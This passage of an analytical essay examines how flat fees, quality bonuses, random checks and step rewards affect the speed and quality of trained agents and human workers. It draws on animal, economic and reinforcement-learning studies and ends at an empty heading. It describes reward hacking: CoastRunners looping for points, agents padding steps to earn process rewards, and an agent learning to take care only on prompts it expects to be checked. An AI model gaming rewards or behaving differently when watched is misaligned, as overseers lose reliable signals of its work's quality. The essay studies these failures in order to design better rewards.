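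The model reproduces the odd finding that hungry animals do everything faster, even actions that bring no food. When Niv, Daw and Dayan raised the value of food by half in one simulation, the simulated rat pressed the lever more often and also became quicker at unrelated behaviour such as grooming. Hunger meant that the rat missed out on more reward during the time it spent on any action, so it sped up all of them. In the same way, a fee on some summaries makes an agent work faster on the rest. Niv, Daw and Dayan suggested that the background level of dopamine represents the average reward rate in the brain. They did not fit the model's parameters to data, so it agrees with real animals only in the pattern and direction of its effects.

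The model also explains why payment per response produces faster work than payment by elapsed time. On a ratio schedule, an animal earns food after a certain number of presses, or with a fixed chance at each press. On an interval schedule, a timer runs, and the first press after it expires brings the food. Animals respond faster on ratio schedules, even when experimenters match the timing of the rewards. On a random interval schedule with mean T, the chance that a press pays off is

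1 − exp(−τ/T),

which increases with the delay. Waiting makes the next press more likely to pay, so part of the cost of delay comes back, and the best delay is longer than on a ratio schedule.

In an invented example, K = 1 and each piece of food is worth 10. If one press in ten brings food, the best delay is 2, and food arrives every 20 units of time on average. If the food is instead on a timer that takes 20 units on average to expire and restarts whenever the animal collects, the best delay is about 5.8, and food arrives every 23 units. The animal presses about a third as often and loses little food.

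A flat fee per output is a ratio schedule. An interval schedule, unlike a time wage, still requires an output, but finishing several outputs in quick succession earns hardly more than finishing one. A developer could reward an agent on an interval schedule to remove most of the incentive to hurry, but the agent would produce fewer outputs.

Guitart-Masip, Beierholm and colleagues (2011), in *Vigor in the Face of Fluctuating Rates of Reward*, tested the link between reward rate and speed in 39 people. Each trial began with an offer of 1 to 100 pence for picking the odd one out of three figures within 500 milliseconds, or 400 in a fifth of the trials. The offers drifted slowly up and down, so the recent average varied separately from the current offer. Participants had 27 minutes to complete as many trials as they could, and finished between 383 and 467. They received £5 plus their winnings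 from a random tenth of the trials.

People responded faster when the recent average reward was high (t(38) = −4.68, p < 0.0001). The offer on the current trial had no significant effect (p = 0.26), which surprised the researchers, since people had to be quick to win it. In the model, though, the average reward determines how much a person gives up by taking longer. The effect was modest. The average reward and six other variables, including repeated figures and the wait before they appeared, together explained 7.7% of the variation in a typical person's reaction times.

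The task was deliberately easy, and participants chose correctly in 92.8% of trials. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the reward rate influences how fast people work, but it does not show whether they give up quality for a higher rate. The experiment also imposed a deadline, which the original model lacks.

### What trained agents do

No published experiment appears to have trained agents on a queue of outputs while varying the balance between a flat fee and pay for quality, but several have tested parts of the derivation.

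The most direct test, *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022), concerns the marginal value theorem. Wispinski and colleagues put simulated agents in a flat world, 32 metres square, with two patches. An agent in a patch received a reward at every step, starting at 1/30 and shrinking by about 1% per step. Entering one patch restored the other to its full value, so the agent had to choose when to leave one for the other. The colour of a patch showed its current reward. They trained twelve agents, three at each of four discount factors, and varied the distance between patches from 5 to 12 metres.

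The agents stayed in a patch for 122 steps on average and took 58 steps to reach the next one. They stayed about 10 steps longer for each extra metre between patches, in line with the theorem's prediction. They left 15.8 steps later than the theorem prescribes. Wispinski and colleagues calculated the prescribed leaving time from the reward rate each agent achieved. An agent that forages badly has a lower rate and therefore a later prescribed time, so the figure, if anything, understates the delay.

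Discounting accounted for most of the delay in leaving. An agent that leaves a patch gives up a small reward now for larger ones after the journey, and discounting reduces the value of those later rewards. Compared with the best policy for their own discount factors, the agents left only 0.9 steps late on average, which was not significantly different from zero. Some errors in opposite directions offset each other in that average, since the agents stayed too long at distances of 6 and 8 metres and left too early at 12. Ordinary reinforcement learning still came close to the predicted balance between staying and moving on, but no patch gave a flat reward on arrival.

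In a second experiment, *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained networks to watch noisy moving dots and report whether they were drifting left or right. The networks could answer at any moment and earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fifteen networks were trained at each discount factor, and those with a factor closer to 1, for which delay reduced the reward's value less, took longer and were more accurate. This agrees with the formula for one discounted output, in which lighter discounting lengthens the work. The experiment had no flat fee, which in this task would be a reward for any answer, right or wrong.

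The networks had to train on noisy dots to learn to take their time. In the main experiment, they averaged 93.3% correct, against 80.3% for an idealised observer that used a single step of motion. Networks trained only on noiseless dots, where extra time did not improve answers, did no better on average than the single-step observer when tested on noisy dots.

The nearest equivalent in language models comes from having a model solve several problems in one response. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a model, for example, three mathematics problems in one prompt with a shared budget of 5,120 tokens, so a long solution to the first problem could leave no room for the third. The reward was the share of correct answers plus a component for the required format, with no penalty for length.

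In a follow-up, *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this the opportunity cost of reasoning tokens and give a formula for it. The change in expected accuracy reward from extra reasoning on one problem is the increase in the chance of solving it, minus the summed chances of solving the problems it displaces, all divided by the number of problems. For example, if extra reasoning in a batch of three raises the chance of solving the first problem by 10 percentage points but displaces the third, which the model would solve half the time, the expected accuracy reward falls by about 0.13.

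The model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on sets of three problems with a cap of 8,000 tokens. Between the first 50 and last 50 of 1,000 training steps, the average response shrank by 26.7%, from 6,867 tokens to 5,034, while the accuracy reward rose from 0.142 to 0.509. Responses lengthened slightly near the end as accuracy continued to improve. This fits the formula, since extra reasoning raises the reward when it displaces nothing.

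The model kept writing shorter responses when it later received one problem at a time, even though saving tokens no longer made room for another answer. Across nine benchmarks, its responses were 24% shorter than the starting model's, and its average accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 68.8%. In the first paper, a model with 4 billion parameters used 16% to 32% fewer tokens and improved on all five benchmarks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters used 40% to 63% fewer, but its accuracy fell from 40.0% to 33.3% on one set of competition problems and from 91.4% to 87.6% on another benchmark. According to the paper's summary, accuracy was consistently maintained or improved, but the paper's table shows these drops for the smaller model.

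These results support the view that competition for a shared budget shortens work, but they do not isolate the effect of a fee. The first paper's format component adds reward only if all three answers appear in the required form, so it works as a fee for completing the set and may itself encourage brevity. The follow-up reports only one mixture, with a weight of 2 on accuracy and 1 on format.

Work on reinforcement schedules in trained agents has instead studied whether they can keep time. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019) found that trained agents could solve a task that required them to time an interval, and *Chronocooked* (2026) is a benchmark for the same ability. Neither compares rewarding agents per response with rewarding them by elapsed time, so the predicted difference in speed has been derived but not tested in trained agents.

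### Where the derivation can fail

The reward rate describes a long run of outputs, but training episodes may be short. Suppose an episode lasts 2 units of time and each output needs 1 unit of changeover time. The agent can complete either one output with 1 unit of work, at a quality of 0.63, or two blank ones. With b = 1, the single output earns a + 0.63 and the two blanks earn 2a. A flat fee below 0.63 doesn't change the agent's choice, but a higher one makes it submit two blanks. In the endless queue, quality would instead fall gradually as the fee rose.

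The fee has even less effect on a fixed batch. If the agent has three outputs to complete in 6 units of time, it does best to spend 1 unit on each, whatever the fee, because it can collect no more fees after the third. A fee of 1, which produces blanks in the endless queue, leaves the quality of this batch at 0.63. If every training episode contains a single output, the agent never learns that finishing early brings another fee, even if users later run it on a queue.

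Heavy discounting also changes the best pace, and the direction depends on when the reward arrives. The foraging agents received rewards throughout their stay, and discounting kept them there longer. The summary writer receives its reward at the end of each summary, so extra work delays that reward and all later ones. With no fee and k, s and b at 1, its best time falls from 1.15 without discounting to 1.05 at a discount rate of 0.1, and to 0.59 at a rate of 1. Training such an agent with heavy discounting will produce faster and worse summaries than maximizing the reward rate would.

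The shape of the quality curve matters more than either of these. The derivation assumes that the first moment of work is the most productive, but a proof or a working program may be worth nothing until the agent has worked on it for a considerable time. Suppose quality stays at zero for 1 unit of time and then follows the usual curve, with k, s and b at 1 as before. Without a fee, the agent works for 2.5 units and reaches a quality of 0.78. As the fee rises to about 0.32, quality falls gradually to 0.68. Just above that fee, blank outputs earn more, and the best policy drops from 2.1 units of work to none. With the usual curve and no delay, quality would still be about 0.52 at the same fee and would reach zero only at a fee of 1.

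A slow start in quality also makes the mistake hard to undo. Once an agent hands in blanks, working slightly longer on each one adds no quality and delays the next fee, so training steers it back to blanks. Even after the developer removed the fee, the agent would have to try working much longer on an output to discover that doing so earns more reward.

To predict how a fee will affect a real agent, we therefore need to measure the agent's quality curve. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes an experiment that would do this for reasoning models. Researchers would run the same model on the same problem repeatedly, randomly assign a token budget to each run, and record how often the answer is correct at each budget.

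## When the payment does not measure quality: theory and experiments with workers

In the previous section, the summary writer's quality score was accurate, but real scores usually miss something. For example, a grader can count how many of an article's main points a summary covers but overlook one that it gets wrong. Economists have studied the same problem in employment since the early 1990s, and their models show when an employer should pay less for the part of the work that is easy to measure.

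### Two activities and one measure

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out the standard model. A worker divides effort between two activities, such as producing units and getting them right. The employer values both but can measure only the first, so it pays a salary plus a rate on the measured activity. Putting more effort into one activity makes effort on the other more burdensome. The worker dislikes risk, and luck affects the measurement. Even without any incentive, the worker will do a certain amount of work, because they prefer that amount to doing none.

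Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, restate the model with a quadratic cost of effort. A cost of that kind, with convenient numbers, is

½[(x − 1)² + (y − 1)² + (x − 1)(y − 1)],

where x is effort on quantity and y is effort on quality. On a pure salary, the worker puts one unit into each. With a rate p on quantity, the worker's best choice is

x = 1 + 4p/3 and y = 1 − 2p/3.

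The rate pays nothing for neglecting quality. Effort on quality falls because the extra effort on quantity has made it more costly.

Suppose a unit of y is worth m times as much to the employer as a unit of x. The employer sets the salary just high enough for the worker to take the job and keeps the rest of the value, which is

1 + m + p(4 − 2m)/3 − 2p²/3.

The best rate is therefore p = 1 − m/2. If the two kinds of effort are equally valuable, the employer should pay half of what a unit of x is worth. This gives the employer a payoff of 2.17, compared with 2.00 from either paying the full worth or paying only a salary. If effort on quality is worth twice as much, the best rate is zero, and a rate of 0.5 lowers the employer's payoff from 3.00 to 2.83.

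Risk lowers the best rate further. If r is the worker's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the random error in the measurement, the best rate becomes (4 − 2m)/(4 + 3rσ²). With m = 1 and rσ² = 1, it falls from 0.5 to 0.29.

A pure salary can be best even without risk aversion. Holmström and Milgrom describe a contractor who cares only about total effort, not how it is divided between measured and unmeasured work. Any positive rate for the measured work draws all the effort to it. If the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured work, the best linear contract is a pure salary. On a salary, the contractor has no reason to prefer either kind of work and is willing to divide the effort as the client wishes.

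### A measure that is right on average

George Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, left out risk aversion and examined a faulty measure on its own. His worker learns something about each job before choosing how hard to work. In a simple linear version, effort a adds va to the employer's value and ga to the measure, and v and g vary from job to job. The worker earns b per unit of the measure, bears a cost of a²/2, and so chooses a = bg. The best rate is

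b = E[vg] / E[g²],

where E denotes the average over jobs. It yields a fraction E[vg]² / (E[v²]·E[g²]) of what a perfect measure would yield.

Suppose half the jobs are important, with v = 1.5, and half are routine, with v = 0.5. A measure with g = 1 on every job yields 80% of the attainable value. A measure that reverses the difference, with g = 0.5 on important jobs and 1.5 on routine ones, yields 36%, and the best rate falls from 1 to 0.6. Keeping the rate at 1 yields 20%. Both measures equal the true value on average, but their usefulness depends on whether effort raises the measure most on the jobs where it raises the value most.

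### Which premises hold for a trained agent

As the first section explained, risk aversion and dislike of effort don't carry over to a trained agent by default. But an agent's activities still compete with each other when it has limited time or tokens. A version of Baker's result also applies, since the result doesn't depend on risk aversion. An agent with limited time spends it on the jobs where time raises the score most.

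Neglect is more severe because the agent faces no penalty for effort. Suppose the summary writer divides four minutes per article between covering the main points and checking their accuracy. Coverage and accuracy each follow the usual quality curve with k = 0.5 per minute, and true quality is their average. With two minutes on each, coverage, accuracy and true quality are all 0.63. If the reward measures only coverage, the best policy spends all four minutes on it. Coverage rises to 0.86, accuracy falls to zero and true quality falls to 0.43. Halving the reward for coverage does not change this policy, because no other term in the objective competes with it.

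Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. They describe the world as a list of attributes, each of which has a minimum level and each of which people want more of. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources. The reward rises with some attributes and omits the others. If the agent keeps increasing its reward until the world stops changing, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which people can end up arbitrarily badly off, and show that people do better if they can revise the reward while the agent is acting.

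The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that cutting one attribute always frees resources for another. This excludes cases where the summary writer has time to spare and can cover more without losing accuracy. It also excludes cases where coverage and accuracy improve together, which may happen when an agent learns to understand an article better and so covers more of it with fewer mistakes. The theorem also assumes that optimisation continues to the end, whereas developers often stop training earlier.

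A contractor on a salary can follow the client's wishes, but an agent learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every policy. For a developer, the argument for a pure salary therefore becomes an argument for leaving the model as it is instead of training it on the faulty measure.

Part of the original theory applies again when training penalizes the agent for drifting from a reference copy of the model, because this penalty, like the worker's cost of effort, is lowest at a positive amount of work. A modest reward for coverage then shifts only part of the agent's time toward coverage, and the weight of the reward relative to the penalty matters. The best weight may be small or, if the omitted quality is valuable enough, zero.

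### Paying for attempts and for correct answers

A flat fee per attempt can reduce quality even when the employer measures quality perfectly, as derived in the previous section. In *Loss Aversion and the Quantity-Quality Tradeoff*, Rubin, Samek and Sheremeta (2016) tested combinations of a flat fee and a quality bonus on 287 students, who had five minutes to add sets of five two-digit numbers by hand. Every student earned $0.10 per attempt, right or wrong, plus a bonus of $0 to $3 per correct answer, depending on their group. There were 60 problems, and the submit button appeared only after five seconds on each, so a student could earn up to $6 by typing nonsense.

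The last column of the table gives the share of students who would have earned more by working carefully. Rubin and colleagues estimated this share from each student's speed in a later round that paid only for correct answers.

| Bonus per correct answer | Attempted | Correct | Average error rate | Seconds per problem | Careful work pays better for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | 31.4 | 5.5 | 70% | 13.4 | 0% |
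| $0.05 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 54% | 16.3 | 0% |
| $0.25 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 31% | 19.5 | 15% |
| $0.50 | 17.7 | 10.7 | 33% | 18.9 | 76% |
| $1.00 | 13.4 | 10.9 | 18% | 23.6 | 98% |
| $3.00 | 13.6 | 11.6 | 16% | 23.1 | 100% |

A higher bonus made students slower and more accurate, as the theory predicts. But most of the increase in correct answers came at bonuses of $0.25 or less, when most students could still earn more by submitting nonsense. The number of correct answers did not differ significantly between the two middle bonuses and the two highest. The higher bonuses mainly reduced the number of wrong answers, which is worth paying for only if wrong answers do harm.

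An agent trained to the best policy for these payments would respond to the bonus more abruptly than the students did. Nonsense earns $0.02 per second, so an agent that needs 30 seconds for a correct answer earns more by working carefully only if the bonus exceeds $0.50. Like the proof in the previous section, an unfinished sum earns no bonus, so the best policy switches at that point from all nonsense to all careful work. Below $0.50, the agent would submit 60 nonsense answers. The students in the group without a bonus attempted about half that number and solved five or six problems for no extra pay. A bonus that gets people to work carefully may therefore be too small to have the same effect on an agent.

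Rubin and colleagues attribute some of the differences between students to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They measured it by offering the students gambles. The more loss-averse students attempted more problems and solved fewer, mainly when there was little or no bonus. The link was strongest with no bonus, when careful work was not a gamble that a loss-averse student would avoid, so the measure may also reflect how closely a student attended to the money. An agent trained to maximize expected return has no loss aversion unless the reward function builds it in.

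### How often someone checks

Employers can inspect a sample of the work when they cannot inspect all of it. For *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013) hired 60 students in Shenzhen, China, to type survey questionnaires into a computer, and 59 completed the four weeks. Each day, a manager checked half of the workers in the morning shift and a tenth of those in the afternoon shift. The same questionnaires had already been typed for another project, so the researchers could count every error, including those the manager never saw.

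For the first seven working days after training, everyone earned 50 yuan a day, and the manager reprimanded workers for poor results. For the last ten days, workers earned 1.2 yuan per questionnaire. If the manager checked a worker, that day's pay fell by a percentage equal to 1.5 times the worker's error rate. A worker who typed 50 questionnaires with 4% errors would earn 60 yuan if unchecked and 56.4 yuan if checked.

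| | Errors, time pay | Errors, piece rate | Words per day, time pay | Words per day, piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% checked | 3.54% | 3.69% | 14,200 | 15,900 |
| 50% checked | 3.54% | 3.37% | 11,300 | 12,200 |

Under the piece rate, the loosely checked workers typed 12% more and made slightly more errors, while the closely checked workers typed 8% more and made slightly fewer errors. The closely checked group's fall in errors was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two groups' changes in errors was. Both groups switched to the piece rate at the same time, so part of the rise in output may come from practice. Under time pay, the closely checked workers typed 20% less than the loosely checked workers and were no more accurate. Heywood and colleagues suggest that checks without financial consequences demotivated people, but the closely checked group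 always worked in the morning, so time of day could explain some of the gap.

The fines were small. At the initial error rate, eliminating every error would have raised expected pay by about 2.7% under close checking and 0.5% under loose checking. An agent trained on this formula would give up at most that much speed for perfect accuracy. Its incentive depends only on the probability of a check multiplied by the size of the fine, so checking 10% of its work with a multiplier of 7.5 is equivalent to checking 50% with a multiplier of 1.5. A risk-averse person might respond to the two schemes differently.

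Random checks make the training signal noisier. Suppose four summaries of one article all contain the same error, and the grader checks two of them. Group-normalised training makes the checked pair less likely and the unchecked pair more likely, though all four are equally bad. This noise averages out over many groups, but the agent needs more attempts to learn.

Making workers redo rejected work is an alternative to fining them. In a tree-thinning experiment that Heywood and colleagues cite, workers on a piece rate had to redo trees that failed an inspection, and output rose without a loss of quality. The same rule would suit an agent with a queue of outputs to produce, because redoing a rejected output takes time and brings no second fee.

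### What workers infer from the contract

Piece rates sometimes improve quality even when the employer has not promised to reward it. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues hired temporary workers in Chicago for two days to prepare letters for a charity. They paid 35 workers $9 an hour and another 31 workers $8 an hour plus $0.20 per envelope, which came to about $10.60 an hour in total. The workers did not know they were in an experiment, or that research assistants would later open every envelope to check for mistakes.

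| Per envelope, except output | Hourly pay | Piece rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes per hour | 14 | 13 | 0.70 |
| Critical errors, such as a wrong address | 0.034 | 0.0032 | 0.022 |
| Other packing errors | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Errors in the paperwork | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.0065 |

The piece rate did not increase output, but it was associated with fewer paperwork errors and fewer critical errors. The paperwork result is more convincing than the one for critical errors. Under hourly pay, critical errors have a standard deviation of 0.17, roughly what a single worker with an error in nearly every envelope would produce. The p-value for critical errors comes from a rank-based test, which limits the influence of one such worker, but it rises to 0.083 in a regression with controls.

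Al-Ubaydli and colleagues attribute the result to workers' beliefs about monitoring. A worker on a short job does not know how well the employer can monitor quality. An employer who offers a piece rate must at least be able to count envelopes, so the worker may infer that the employer also watches for mistakes. To test whether workers were repaying higher wages with better work, the researchers also paid a separate group $18 an hour. Neither output nor errors changed significantly once the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics.

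A laboratory experiment with students in San Diego tested the explanation directly. A quarter of the managers could use a piece rate at no cost and detected all low-quality work, for which the worker paid a fine. The other managers had to pay to use a piece rate and could not detect low-quality work. Workers saw their contract but not which type of manager they had, and chose an effort level of 1 or 2 for quantity and for quality. The figures below are averages for the sessions in which participants kept the same role throughout.

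| Who chose the contract | Quantity, fixed pay | Quantity, piece rate | Quality, fixed pay | Quality, piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer, at random | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| The manager | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The piece rate raised quantity and lowered quality when a computer chose the pay scheme, as Holmström and Milgrom predict, but it raised both when managers chose. Managers who could not monitor almost never offered a piece rate, so workers who expected their work to be checked were right. The experiment shows that beliefs about monitoring can reverse the piece rate's effect on quality, but it cannot show that the envelope packers reasoned this way.

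A trained agent does not infer that its work will be checked merely because its reward function includes a fee per output. It learns from the checks that happened in training, and it can learn to recognise when a check is likely. If the prompts whose answers a grader examines closely look different from the rest, the agent maximises its reward by taking care with those and rushing the others. An agent trained where fees and checks went together might also stay careful for a while when there is a fee but no check, until further training changes its behaviour. Whether a language model draws conclusions from a contract described in its prompt is a separate question about promised pay.

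### Workers who care about the task

*Paying Gig Workers* (Butschek, González Amor and colleagues, 2019) studied replacing part of the pay for quality with a flat fee. At Zalon, a German fashion service, freelance stylists choose outfits for clients online. Clients keep what they like and return the rest. The researchers randomly divided 202 new stylists into two groups for their first two months. One group earned 15% of the value of the clothes that clients kept. The other earned 7.5% plus a flat €6.50 per order.

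Their model builds on Holmström and Milgrom's, with the stylist choosing both the number of orders and the quality of each. The best quality is

q = (γ + ηq*) / (κ + η),

where γ is the commission rate, κ the cost of quality, q* the quality that would be best for everyone and η the strength of the stylist's own motivation to reach it. With κ and q* at 1, halving the commission from 0.15 to 0.075 halves the quality of a stylist with η = 0 but lowers that of a stylist with η = 1 by only 6.5%.

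The fee per order does not appear in the equation. A stylist incurs the cost of quality separately for each order, as in the previous section's case of one output with a time cost, so the fee affects how many orders the stylist accepts but not how much care they take over each.

Halving the commission lowered sales per order by an estimated 4.4%, which was not statistically different from zero. But stylists responded in opposite ways depending on how far they had agreed, before the experiment, with two statements. One was that transforming a client's looks mattered much more to them than earning a lot. Sales per order fell by 17% among stylists with lower agreement scores and rose by about 10% among the rest, although the rise was only weakly significant (p = 0.099). The share of clients who ordered again fell by 53% in the first group and rose by 41% in the second.

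The model predicts a smaller loss among motivated stylists, not a gain. The researchers also did not assign motivation at random, so some other trait could be responsible, though the difference remained after they controlled for personality, education and earnings elsewhere. Motivated stylists sold about a fifth less than the others under the full commission. Butschek and colleagues suggest that they may have been less keen to maximise their earnings, perhaps by selling more expensive items, but a comparison of the value of the clothes clients kept did not clearly support this.

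A trained agent can reproduce part of this pattern. In the theoretical model, motivation acts as a penalty on the squared distance from q*. A penalty for drifting from a reference model works similarly, with the reference model's quality in place of q*, so an agent trained with such a penalty should lose less quality when the reward for quality falls. An agent with no such penalty and no other reward behaves like the stylist with η = 0, except that its quality falls only if it gains something from doing less. Weakening the reward for quality gives neither kind of agent a reason to improve.

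### Who accepts which contract

Pay also affects who does the work. In the Shenzhen experiment, workers who found the job more meaningful typed more and made fewer errors under either form of pay, so an employer could improve both quantity and accuracy by hiring such people, without changing the pay. At the end, 77% of the workers said they preferred the piece rate, but those whose work was closely checked were about 13 percentage points less likely to prefer it, even after allowing for their earnings. If workers could choose their employer, close checks would drive some away as well as change how the rest worked.

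Butschek and colleagues expected the fixed payment to attract more work from Zalon stylists who disliked an uncertain income, but the number of appointments they offered did not change significantly. The stylists were more willing to take risks than German freelancers in general (7.57 against 6.71 on an 11-point scale), perhaps because pure commission had put off more cautious people. The new scheme also paid less per order on average, which may have cancelled any benefit from the steadier income.

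An agent cannot turn down a reward function, so this kind of selection has no direct counterpart in training. Developers, however, select among agents when they train several versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score. Any fault in the score can then affect which version they keep. A developer who compared versions of the summary writer on coverage alone would keep the one that spent all four minutes on coverage, even if no version had been trained on that score.

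## Paying for intermediate steps

A reward that arrives only with the finished output is hard to learn from, even if it measures quality perfectly. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts. If training samples eight attempts at a time, 92% of the groups contain no success. Every attempt in those groups scores zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. When an attempt succeeds, all its tokens get the same advantage, including those from a wrong turn the model later corrected. Working out which actions deserve credit for a result is called the credit assignment problem. Pan and colleagues attribute it to the lack of any reward before the last token.

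Rewards for intermediate steps ease both difficulties. If a task has ten stages and an untrained agent has a 50% chance of completing each one, it finishes the task in about one attempt in a thousand but completes the first stage in about half of its attempts. Rewarding each stage gives the agent something to learn from right away.

For language models, rewards for intermediate steps usually come from a process reward model, a second network that scores each step of a solution. It is trained on steps labelled by people or by a machine. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model write eight continuations from the end of each step and labelled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing can pass this test, because the solution is as easy to complete after it as before.

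### The step becomes the output

When each step earns a reward, an agent can increase its total reward by writing more steps. Suppose a checker gives a reward of 0.2 for each step it approves, and a right answer adds 1. A correct four-step solution then earns 1.8, a correct twenty-step solution earns 5.0, and a wrong twenty-step solution whose steps all pass the checker earns 4.0. If these three attempts form a group, their advantages are −1.35, 1.05 and 0.30, so training makes the short correct solution less likely and the long wrong one more likely.

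Lowering the reward per step only delays the problem. The correct four-step solution outscores the wrong twenty-step one if the reward per step is below 0.0625, but if the model has room for 200 steps, the reward has to be below about 0.005. When all the attempts in a group are correct, group-normalised training gives even a small per-step reward its full effect and favours the attempt with the most steps. As with the queue of summaries, the model scores highest by making each rewarded step as short as the checker will accept.

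This problem arose long before language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated rider to reach a goal. In early experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. In 2016, OpenAI described a similar case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. Its agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. On average, it scored about 20% more than human players.

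### Paying for the change in progress

Both agents profited from a loop that brought them back to where they had been. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to rule this out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which would normally measure progress. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives, in addition to the task's own reward,

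F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode that runs from s₀ to s_T, the discounted payments add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If every final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no action can change it. The same is true from any later state s, so the value of every action available there falls by Φ(s). This leaves the ranking of the actions and the best policy unchanged.

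A deduction at the end offsets the rewards for intermediate steps. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 on the way to the end, the agent receives 0.45, then 0.22, and loses 0.8 on the last move. Discounted to the start, the three amounts sum to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any step reward not of this form changes the best policy for some environment and task reward.

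Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, approach the problem from the loops themselves. They take a progress measure between 0 and 1 and a payment F(φ, ψ) for moving from progress φ to progress ψ. The payment is loop-neutral if every sequence of moves that returns to its starting progress pays zero in total. Chen and colleagues prove that a payment is loop-neutral if and only if

F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ)

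for some function h. A payment of this form cancels around any loop, as above. For the other direction, let h(x) be the payment for moving from 0 to x. The loop from 0 to x and back pays zero, so the way back pays −h(x). The loop from 0 to φ to ψ and back to 0 therefore pays h(φ) + F(φ, ψ) − h(ψ), and setting that to zero gives the formula.

The theorem covers only intermediate rewards that depend on the progress before and after a move and are summed without discounting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the 1999 formula gives a reward of −0.01φ for standing still at progress φ, so it is not loop-neutral in this sense, although it preserves the best policy.

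### An experiment with progress payments

Chen and colleagues applied the idea to agents that answer questions about a series of images. An image disappears when the agent moves on, so the agent has to record what it saw and retrieve the record later. A verifier divides each task into subgoals, ending with the answer. It counts a subgoal as achieved only if the evidence for it is valid and the agent has achieved all its prerequisites. Progress is the share of subgoals achieved, with partial credit for retrieving records. The reward for an action is the change in progress minus a penalty for errors.

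The alternative, rewarding the agent for its current progress after every action, can favor an agent that never finishes. Suppose a task has five subgoals and ten actions. An agent that achieves four subgoals with its first action and then waits receives 0.8 ten times, or 8.0. An agent that advances steadily and answers with its last action receives 5.5. Rewarding the change in progress instead gives the first agent 0.8 and the second 1.0.

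Chen and colleagues compared the rewards by training the same 3-billion-parameter model with each one. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent achieved every subgoal.

| Progress reward | 500 test episodes | 200 held-out episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Change in progress | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| None, only deductions for errors | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Current progress after every action | 22.6% | 12.0% |

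On the 500 test episodes, rewarding the change in progress beat rewarding current progress by 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 5.6. The interval covers variation among test episodes but not among training runs. The agent rewarded for current progress did slightly worse than the one with no progress reward, which fits the prediction. The benefit of rewarding the change over giving no progress reward is less certain, since it amounts to ten episodes in 500, and a version with randomly drawn prerequisites came within six episodes of the version with the real prerequisites.

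Chen and colleagues found a larger benefit with a 7-billion-parameter model. They kept the same method of updating individual actions but replaced a reward for the final answer with the progress reward, which raised full completion from 53.5% to 60.0% of 200 episodes. The trained agent also averaged slightly fewer actions than the model it started from, 15.0 against 15.8.

### Learning speed and wrong measures of progress

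Neither theorem covers how fast an agent learns. If training credits an action with all the reward that follows it, the potential-based rewards after an action in state s always add up to −Φ(s), whatever the action. They then act as a baseline, which reduces noise if Φ(s) is close to the return expected from s and adds noise if it is far off. In group-normalised training with one total per response, they cancel completely because all attempts start from the same prompt. In Q-learning, they have the same effect as starting the value estimates at Φ(s) instead of zero, so they guide the agent's early choices more directly, which can help or hurt.

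The effect of a misleading measure of progress therefore depends on the reward rule. If the designer follows the 1999 formula and sets the final potentials to zero, the best policy stays the same even if the potential rises as the bicycle moves away from its goal. But such a potential can steer training away from that policy for so long that the agent never finds it.

The image agents, by contrast, keep their progress rewards at the end, so an incorrect measure of progress changes what they are trained to do. Even a correct measure can change the choice between partial and full completion. Suppose an agent can either stop with a guaranteed progress score of 0.8 or take a risk that leads to full completion half the time and to no progress otherwise. If only completion is rewarded, the risk has an expected reward of 0.5 and stopping has 0. If progress is rewarded, stopping earns 0.8 and the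 risk still has an expected reward of 0.5. Chen and colleagues prove that only a complete run without errors earns the maximum reward of 1, but this does not determine which option has the higher expected reward when completion is uncertain.

They also calculate that if measured progress is wrong by at most ε at any moment, the sum of the changes is wrong by at most 2ε, however long the episode, while the sum of current progress over T actions can be wrong by Tε. Rewarding changes therefore prevents a lasting error from earning a reward repeatedly. However, if the verifier wrongly accepts the final state, the agent still receives the credit once.

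### Padding in language models

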